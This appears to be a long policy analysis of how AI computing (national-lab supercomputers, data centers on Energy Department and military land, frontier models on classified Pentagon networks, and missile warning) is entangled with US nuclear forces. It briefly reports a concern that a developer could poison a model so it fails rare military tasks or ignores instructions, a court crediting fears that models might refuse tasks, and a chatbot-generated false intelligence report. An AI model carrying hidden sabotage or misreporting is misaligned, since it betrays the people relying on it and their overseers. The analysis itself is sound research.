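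El Capitan at Livermore, the NNSA's most powerful machine, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. It performed 1.742 quintillion calculations per second in its qualifying run, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) put its theoretical peak at 2.79 quintillion. *El Capitan System Readiness* reports that the first users reached it over an unclassified network called CZ before the laboratory accepted the finished system in October 2024. It then moved to classified work. Scientists from all three laboratories use it to maintain old warheads and to develop two new ones, the W87-1 and the W93. Livermore also planned to use it for AI, including assistants trained on classified data.

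Venado, at Los Alamos, is much smaller but more closely tied to the AI industry. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a GPU with a CPU. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory used it for unclassified research into materials, disease and the power grid in its first year, then moved it to a classified network.

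Los Alamos National Laboratory is due to receive two more machines with Nvidia chips. The laboratory expects the first, Mission, to start in 2027, replace an older system called Crossroads and do only classified work. The second, Vision, will build on Venado. The NNSA (2026) expects both to be fully installed in 2027 and 2028, and designed them to run AI agents as well as simulations.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at the laboratories

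OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it had agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. By August 2025 Venado was running the company's o3 model. Los Alamos said that Venado would be used to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The NNSA's acting head listed further uses of AI, such as analyzing diagnostic data and planning experiments. None of these tasks involves detecting an attack or ordering a launch.

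The copy of o3 on Venado would survive an attack on OpenAI's data centers, just as the copies of DeepSeek on Chinese military networks would survive an attack on DeepSeek's. A rival would also hardly slow OpenAI by destroying Venado, which has about a fortieth as many GPUs as the 100,000 that companies can use together for training.

Anthropic first worked with the NNSA on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* dates the partnership to April 2024, when the two began testing whether the company's models could give users dangerous nuclear knowledge. They later worked with the national laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content, to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. The dependence this work creates is more Anthropic's reliance on the NNSA's expertise than any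 warhead's reliance on Anthropic.

Livermore also made Anthropic's Claude models available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use it. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, an NNSA spokesperson said in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. Livermore could therefore lose access to Claude, much as the Israeli unit lost access to Microsoft's cloud.

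A third company, Amazon, is closer to the weapons themselves. In June the NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud with Amazon for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is the legal term for secrets about designing and making nuclear weapons and about producing the nuclear material in them. This is a clearer public link between a commercial cloud company and nuclear weapons than any in the Pentagon's contracts, but it concerns how engineers design and build warheads, not how a president would order their use.

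### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. Its purpose is to connect the country's supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI systems, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

Much of the work is civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, described their subjects as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Anthropic's part, set out in its *Genesis Mission partnership*, covers energy, biology and scientific productivity, and could affect all 17 national laboratories.

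But the program also includes weapons work. In June the NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for flight tests, as a product of the Genesis Mission. Engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight faster and more cheaply than usual. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, connected the vehicle with the nuclear weapons program in his article *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). A foreign analyst could therefore reasonably call the Genesis Mission either a science program or a nuclear one.

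Its new machines are mostly at laboratories known for open science. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was running by November 2026, when it entered the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*. Discovery will follow at Oak Ridge. Two more, Equinox and Solstice, are planned with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes them as in early development.

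Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 GPUs each and calls both modest. He notes that the mission began without new money, and believes the $293 million the Energy Department announced for it in March 2026 came from existing budgets. By July, Horwath was describing the mission as a $5 billion program. A rival trying to delay the next frontier model would still gain far more by attacking a company's training campus than by attacking Lux.

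### How long the country could do without a laboratory computer

If El Capitan were destroyed, the president could still order a launch, because the warheads are already on the missiles and don't need to be simulated before firing. Warning satellites and radars would be unaffected. The laboratories would fall behind on the new warheads and on their studies of how existing ones age, and would compete for time on the remaining machines. After several years without adequate computers, they might have less confidence in some of the older weapons.

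This is functional dependence, but the effects of losing the computer would be too slow to create the pressures Acton described. A president would have months to find out why someone had attacked it. The loss could matter more in a long arms race, when the country might want to design a new weapon quickly and would rely on simulation to do it.

Leaders might still react strongly to what the attack seemed to mean. Livermore and Los Alamos are famous for designing American nuclear weapons, so a strike on either would look like an attack on the nuclear program, whatever the attacker said. For now, a rival has little reason to take that risk because the laboratories' machines play only a small role in frontier AI. The private data centers planned for nuclear sites are more worrying because some would be large enough to be attractive targets.

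### The Energy Department's land

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. In July it chose four of them, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). Companies would lease the land and pay for the buildings and power plants. The Army began a similar program on its bases, and the table includes its first two projects.

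| Site | Company | Planned size | Progress | Other work at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen for lease talks in July 2026 | Tritium for warheads |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Partnership announced in July 2026, completion expected in 2031 | Cleanup of a Cold War uranium plant |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | 245 acres offered | Proposals turned down for now | Uranium parts for warheads, at Y-12 |
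| Idaho National Laboratory | – | About 44,000 acres identified | Applications due in November 2025 | Mainly reactor research |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres, about $2 billion | Chosen for exclusive talks in March 2026, opening planned for fiscal 2027 | Army combat and air defense units |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres, about $2 billion | Chosen for exclusive talks in March 2026, opening planned for fiscal 2029 | Tests of chemical and biological defenses |

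Savannah River has the strongest connection to nuclear weapons of any site where a project is moving ahead. Its five reactors produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Today much of the site's work is cleanup and waste management, but it also handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes a warhead more powerful. About 5.5 percent of tritium decays each year, so the NNSA has to keep replenishing the supply.

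The NNSA (2025) offered ten tracts at Savannah River, totaling 3,103 acres. They make up less than 2 percent of the 310-square-mile site, so a data center there could be miles from the tritium plants. The NNSA (2026) then chose Amentum, an engineering company, to negotiate a lease for a data center with about two gigawatts of generation beside it. The power would come from natural gas at first and from nuclear reactors later, and the special legal rules on attacks near nuclear power plants would then apply. Amentum does not yet have the lease, and the project still needs permits and security reviews.

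Amentum also works on the weapons side of the site, and in June it announced a contract to help design the Tritium Finishing Facility there (Amentum, 2026). The facility and the AI campus need not share any staff or equipment. But a coincidence of this kind can make them appear entangled, because a foreign intelligence officer who looked up the campus's developer would soon find that it was also helping to design a plant for the nuclear arsenal.

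Paducah carries less of this risk. Brookfield, an investment company, would develop and run the campus, and NextEra would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) values the private investment at more than $100 billion. The department did not name an AI company that would use the campus, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether anyone will train frontier models there. State regulators also have to approve the campus's power supply agreement.

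ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes Paducah as another Cold War enrichment site that the government wants to convert. The Energy Department had already announced a similar partnership at Portsmouth, a former enrichment site in Ohio. A rival's strike on either site would hit land with a nuclear history but would not interrupt warhead production.

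At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department offered a 95-acre parcel near the national laboratory and 150 acres at a former enrichment plant, partly inside a national historical park. Neither parcel is at Y-12, the plant that makes uranium parts for warheads. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department received proposals but turned them down to concentrate on Paducah and Portsmouth. Officials gave no other reason, so there is no evidence that they were worried about Y-12. The department has not ruled out a data center at Oak Ridge later.

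Idaho offered far more land than the other three sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* invited companies to combine data centers with new sources of power, including advanced reactors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that applicants could also discuss supplying computing to the government. Under such a deal, a government agency could depend on a site the department had leased for private use.

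### Leases on military bases

In October 2025, the Air Force offered to lease land for AI data centers at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia, and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that leases could last up to 50 years and that the service hoped to choose companies in January 2026. The data centers were to be commercial, although the Air Force might buy services from them, according to *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025). The Air Force also tests the B-21, its new nuclear-capable bomber, at Edwards.

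The Air Force later extended its search to three Alaskan bases, according to Li Jia (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. One of them, Clear Space Force Station, has a radar that helps confirm whether missiles are heading for the United States. A misdirected missile or a fire could do more immediate harm to nuclear early warning there than at any other site on offer. Most of the newer projects were still being bid on and assessed, and had no formal contracts.

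Under the plans for Fort Bliss and Dugway, Carlyle and CyrusOne would pay to build, run and eventually remove data centers on Army land, and the Army would receive some of the computing capacity in return. Li reported that the Army's long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data and a power supply. This goes well beyond co-location, because if the Army comes to rely on that capacity, an attack on the commercial data center will also be an attack on a military computing system, even if the attacker cares only about the commercial computing.

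*The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Army had received 200 proposals in a wider call for ideas from industry and was moving ahead with data centers. In November the Army offered land at nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Several of the others are arsenals and depots. Leases would run for 25 years, and companies have until January 18, 2027 to apply, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Army would accept a power plant with or without a data center, but not a data center alone.

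It insists on power plants because it wants electricity for its bases. Developers must be able to keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants the first right to its electricity during a grid outage, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*.

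These terms tie the base to the data center regardless of what the data center's computers are doing. An attacker who hit the power plant to stop a training run would also destroy the base's emergency power supply. This would have little effect on the base while the public grid was working. But if the attacker had also disrupted the grid, perhaps to shut down other data centers, the base could lose both supplies.

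If the Air Force leased land at Clear on the terms it set for the first five bases, the radar might keep working after an attack on the developer's power plant, since it presumably has its own generators. But officers would learn that someone had attacked a power source for a missile-warning station, and they might learn this before they knew anything about a training run.

### The case for building there

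Officials have strong practical reasons for using this land. Paducah already has transmission lines, water, fiber-optic cables and space, which could save years compared with building on an empty field. Federal land also helps the government avoid local resistance, which SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes as one of the government's aims. In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. The armed forces gain backup power and, at the first two Army sites, computing that they don't have to buy with public money.

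Guarded land could also make the AI safer from theft and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja thought security at most AI companies was lax. A military base has fences, patrols and controlled gates, which would help stop someone from walking in to copy a model or damage the cooling system. They would do little against hackers in another country and nothing against a missile. Many of the sites are also far from large cities, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advised.

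Being near a nuclear weapons plant might even protect a data center. Rivals may leave an AI campus at Savannah River alone if they believe that a strike there could start a nuclear crisis. Kroenig and Massa made a similar argument about mixing nuclear and conventional missiles. But this would deter only a rival that takes the danger seriously, and a government desperate to stop a dangerous AI project might attack anyway. The United States would then have put one of its most tempting targets beside a plant that its nuclear arsenal needs.

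Paducah offers most of the practical benefits without this risk. It has more land, water and power than the Savannah River project, and no warhead production next door. Savannah River would need some advantage over Paducah to justify it, such as the chance to build a second campus sooner, because Paducah is not due to be finished until 2031.

### A strike beside a weapons plant

Losing the tritium plants at Savannah River for a few months would have almost no effect on American nuclear forces, because tritium decays slowly. An enemy planning a disarming attack would aim first at missile silos, submarine bases, bombers and command posts. An explosion only at Savannah River would therefore be weak evidence that a disarming attack had begun.

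As a rough illustration, the invented figures from the earlier launch calculation imply that a government should disperse its missiles once it thinks the chance of a disarming attack is above about 13 percent. If its estimate starts at 1 percent, then to raise it that far, an event has to be about 15 times as likely when a disarming attack is coming as when it isn't. The destruction of an early-warning radar could plausibly meet that standard, but a hit on a data center near a tritium plant is probably too weak as evidence.

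In a crisis the starting estimate would be higher. If the government put the chance of a disarming attack at 5 percent, an event only three times as likely with an attack coming as without one would push the estimate past the same threshold. Officials might well judge that a strike on a nuclear weapons site is that much more likely when an attack is coming, particularly in the first hour, before anyone knew which building had been hit.

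The moments before impact could be worse. Warning crews can predict only roughly where a ballistic missile will land, so they might be unable to tell whether missiles heading for Savannah River would hit an AI campus or a tritium plant a few miles away. They would have to report that missiles were heading for a nuclear weapons site. If the same missiles were heading for a private campus in Indiana, the United States would still be under attack, but officials would have one less reason to think the attack was nuclear.

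## 2024 to 2026: frontier models on classified military networks

American forces already use frontier models in war, where the work is far more urgent than studying how plutonium ages. They run copies of the models on classified networks, and those copies would keep working if an enemy destroyed the campus where a company had trained them. Destroying the classified data center that runs the copies would do harm much sooner. In 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which made the only frontier model on its classified networks, and learned how long it takes to replace a model.

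### From one supplier to eight

In May 2024 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top secret networks, although the government still had to accredit it for classified work, according to Fortune (2024). That November Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude for secret work through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), and in February 2026 it was still the only one there. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that one key reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy.

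In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three of its competitors, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions the workflows would support.

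For unclassified work, the Pentagon opened the website GenAI.mil in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model and more than 3 million potential users. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, both cleared for impact level 5. People use ChatGPT there for planning, logistics and administration, including travel forms. An attack that shut down GenAI.mil would inconvenience many users, but they could still fill in forms by hand.

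By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and a smaller company, Reflection, but not Anthropic. The agreements cover secret networks and "impact level 7", which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

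### How a model gets onto a classified network

A company trains the model on its own or rented commercial chips, without secret data. After security checks, staff transfer the model's weights and the software that runs it to the classified network on a physical drive or through a tightly controlled link. The model then runs on chips inside that network. Questions and secret documents stay there too, and the developer ordinarily can't see them.

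Users still have to connect the model to databases, write standing instructions, build agents for repeated tasks and test whether the answers are good enough. The copy stays the same until someone brings in a newer version and repeats the checks, so it often lags behind the public version. Even for unclassified work, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

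A missile that hits the training campus can't damage a copy of the model already on the classified network. Covert sabotage of the training run might affect that network, because if the company didn't notice, the Pentagon could copy the damaged model onto its networks at the next update.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had a similar worry about a company's own staff. He said a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored instructions, according to Fortune (2026). Tests would probably catch a model that was bad at everything, but might miss one that failed only in rare circumstances. A government that discovered such a flaw during a crisis would have good reason to think the saboteur had targeted its armed forces, even if the saboteur had only wanted to delay a commercial product.

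### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Talks failed in February 2026, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement for classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department accepts that the terms prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

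Anthropic sued in two courts because the two designations rested on different laws, which required challenges in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban, which had put Livermore's access to Claude in doubt, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

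The September ruling leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that by mid-March the Pentagon had already ordered contractors to disclose how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin phasing out their use.

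In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause "important military operations to fail". A developer normally cannot switch off a copy on a classified network from outside, but the model can still refuse a task because of how the developer trained it. The American government has therefore argued in open court that its operations could fail if a commercial model stopped working. It may have exaggerated to win its case, but a rival's planners could still believe it. If the rival attacked an American AI company, it would also find it harder to claim that it had thought the company irrelevant to the armed forces.

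### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-known military use of frontier models is in the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. According to Defense One (2026), the software generates targets, matches them with munitions and assesses the damage after a strike. A language model such as Claude is only one of its many components, which also include specialized models that find objects in satellite images.

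Claude's first publicly reported combat use was in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the military reportedly used it through Palantir, and that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the opening air attack of the war with Iran, within hours of the president's order to stop using them. Targeting software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Military Times.

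We can't tell from those numbers how many of the targets the military would have hit anyway. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who say that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while planners choose fixed ones in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The school was one of these fixed targets, and an American missile killed an estimated 120 children there in late February. Investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange data, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The strike is therefore poor evidence about errors made by AI, though it shows how easily outdated information can remain in a fast targeting process.

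If AI is most useful against moving targets, losing it would also matter most against them. These targets include mobile missile launchers, which American damage-limitation plans depend on finding. There is no public evidence that Maven is used to find Russian or Chinese launchers. But software that finds mobile launchers in one war could in principle find them in another, and either country might assume that the Pentagon had considered this use. Losing such software could then put American leaders under the pressure that Acton called the damage-limitation window.

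Iran's side also used commercial AI. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build a system for tracking American warships from public information. A commercial data center can thus do military work for its own country's enemy without its owner knowing.

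### How long it took to replace Claude

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official had conceded before the break that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The Pentagon did not know how much it used Claude and was reportedly asking its commands for that information. In early March it gave itself six months to remove the model from its classified networks.

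Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that changing the model itself would take minutes, but retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

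The delay came mostly from what people had built around the model. A contractor whose work could be worth more than $1 billion had to rebuild parts of its software, according to Air Force Times. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff were slow to switch because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, and some organizations considered phasing it out in a way that would let them return to it quickly if the dispute ended. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) reported that Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct American forces in a war with China, had relied heavily on Claude and was trying to become "model-neutral".

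*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10, about six months after the designation, Michael said roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. He expected the rest to follow by the end of September. He said all the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and that some Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael had every reason to describe the change as a success, but he also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on one model.

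The next replacement will probably take less than six months. Reluctance and negotiations with new suppliers took up part of that time in the previous one, and the Pentagon now has several companies' models to choose from. Maven, which forces needed every day, moved faster than the rest.

In another respect the migration was an easy test, because the Pentagon could keep Claude running while it prepared the new models, and did so through a war. An attack on a data center might destroy the old model, the agents and the files they searched all at once. Staff would work harder than they did in March but might skip the testing. I would expect urgent tasks to resume within days if a second site already had another model and the data, and more elaborate workflows to take weeks or months.

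### What would fail, and when

Three different losses are possible, and they take effect at very different speeds.

| What the Pentagon loses | First day | First weeks | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's training campus | Classified copies keep running | Updates may arrive late | The copies fall behind newer models, unless another company supplies one |
| A classified inference site | Tools that run only there stop, and other sites may slow down | Urgent work resumes elsewhere if the data survived | Capacity stays lower until new chips arrive |
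| A vendor, through a ban, dispute or bankruptcy | Copies keep running unless someone orders them off | Staff begin moving to another model | Most work has moved, as it had by September 2026 |

The effect of losing a classified site depends on spare capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon runs its models at two sites, each of which can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 70. If an attack destroys one, the other receives 140 requests a minute and can answer 100, so 40, or about 29 percent, have to wait. If half of all requests are urgent, the surviving site can answer all 70 urgent ones and 30 of the others, as long as somebody has decided in advance which requests go first.

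In the opening days of a war, demand might double. The surviving site would then receive 140 urgent requests a minute and leave at least 40 unanswered. It would do worse if the destroyed site had held the only copy of the intelligence files that the model searches. Amazon has two secret and two top secret regions, but the Pentagon does not publish how much of their capacity is idle or which tasks could move between them.

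Losing a campus used only for training would pose less entanglement risk, because the effects would be slow and American leaders would have weeks to establish that their targeting and intelligence tools still worked. They would not have that time if the company also ran classified work on the campus, because a single strike would then take away both the model officers were using that day and the one they expected next year.

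What leaders believe in the first hours also matters. OpenAI and Google have publicly agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's most secret networks, so an official who heard that one of the companies' campuses was on fire might reasonably ask whether Maven had gone down. A technician at the classified site could check on a screen, but the official might not know which technician to call, since in February the Pentagon was still asking its own commands where they used Claude.

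### The false report about a Chinese ship

Models on classified networks can also contribute to a crisis while working normally. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false American intelligence report prepared using AI stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

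An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. According to Schuler, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

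The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. But boarding a nuclear power's ship over a false accusation about nuclear weapons would have been dangerous, and the error got through every stage except the last.

People were involved throughout. The analyst read the chatbot's answer and commanders read the report, but it was in the usual format and gave them no obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied its main claim. Research described by Defense One (2026) suggests that the analyst's trust was not unusual. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on an answer even when they know it is wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board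 a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources mentioned similar earlier errors and said the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them.

A second opinion helps less if it comes from the same model. Suppose an analyst wrongly reports a nuclear cargo in 1 case out of 50. Two analysts who make their mistakes independently would both be wrong in 1 case out of 2,500. If they both ask the same chatbot about the same files, they may make the same mistake, and the chance of two false reports could be close to 1 in 50. American missile warning uses both infrared satellites and radars to avoid this problem. Intelligence analysts have no such protection unless someone checks which model and files each analyst used.

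The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI can give leaders false confidence through the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that inform nuclear decisions, as well as through nuclear command. The false report that a ship was carrying nuclear components for China fits that concern. Chambers and colleagues counted on analysts to ask whether a reported attack made political sense, and the false report would have made such an attack seem more plausible. Officials caught the mistake because a cargo ship moves slowly enough for them to go back to the original intelligence. They would have far less time after a warning of incoming missiles.

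## 2024 to 2026: AI in missile warning and missile defense

Officers who watch for incoming missiles have far less time to catch a mistake than analysts who track cargo ships. No public evidence shows that any government has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but American commanders want AI to help them interpret warnings. The Pentagon is also building Golden Dome, a missile shield that depends on fast software to connect its sensors to its weapons. The shield is the more plausible link between AI compute and nuclear forces, but most of it hasn't been built yet.

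### AI along the warning chain

The American warning chain begins with satellites that detect a launch and ends in a conference call with the president. Missile defense crews can use the same tracking data to aim interceptors.

| Step | Public evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Former officials expect AI to help |
| Satellites and radars track the missile | Companies are offering AI tools for Golden Dome |
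| Crews judge whether the attack is real | Strategic Command plans to use AI for "situational awareness" |
| Leaders confer | Strategic Command plans to use AI to speed up decisions |
| The president decides on nuclear use | American policy rules out handing this to AI |
| Crews fire interceptors | A prototype for Guam recommends what to fire |

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people, according to the Arms Control Association. According to a Modern War Institute essay, Cotton promised a "tailored" use of AI but was vague about how far it would reach into nuclear command.

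The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites job advertisements in which General Dynamics sought an AI engineer at Strategic Command to make command and control less complex, and Lockheed Martin sought an AI researcher at the command's Nebraska headquarters to work on nuclear deterrence. Such advertisements are decent evidence of what contractors hope to build, but they don't show what officers use today.

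John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony unless the two men defined the scope of NC3 differently. A tool that summarizes intelligence for Strategic Command's planners could speed up a nuclear decision without being part of the formal system. Shanahan thought this kind of indirect use was almost certain.

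### What governments have promised about human control

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" at every step that matters for "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise the same year. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the idea at the White House, recalled that it puzzled Pentagon officials, who wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision.

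In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The act does not ban the use of AI in warning or analysis.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the statement was simpler and less expansive than the 2022 promise. He described it as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of the meeting, not as an agreement. It was still an achievement, since China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

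The 2024 joint statement left out the word "informing", which was in the 2022 U.S. promise, so it does not cover most of the warning chain. Suppose software mistakes a satellite signal for ten missiles, an officer passes the alert on, and the president orders a launch. This would comply with the 2024 statement because a person made the decision. Whether it complied with the 2022 promise would depend on whether the officer counted as the human in the loop. According to the Modern War Institute, Herbert Lin of Stanford University has similarly complained that such promises often leave unclear whether they cover the assessment of early warning or recommendations about targets.

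Neither government can easily check the other's compliance, because countries keep their military uses of AI secret. The statement also doesn't limit attacks on the other side's computers or require anyone to keep nuclear systems and commercial AI apart.

### More time to decide, or false confidence

McGuire told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" is a badly wrong summary of the American position. He expects AI to bring large benefits in detection and early warning, as long as the president makes the decision. Vaddi suggested that a frontier model might combine intelligence from many sources a few minutes faster than people could, and perhaps more accurately. Even two extra minutes would be valuable to a president with less than ten minutes to decide.

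Software can shorten the time between a satellite's detection of a launch and the president's phone call, but it can't make a ground radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. New satellites that track missiles throughout their flight could follow the missile until it rises above the horizon. But many of them, like the satellites that first detect a launch, work by sensing heat, so they wouldn't provide the independent check that radar does.

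Shanahan accepts that AI could make warning more consistent but worries that it will make leaders too sure of what they are told. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, and an early error can spread through several connected systems before it reaches a commander, who might not know that AI had shaped the report.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could matter. Suppose officials in a quiet week put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000. Then a satellite sends an alert that is 200 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The odds rise from 1:999 to 200:999, a probability of about 17 percent. If a radar independently provides equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 40,000:999, or about 98 percent.

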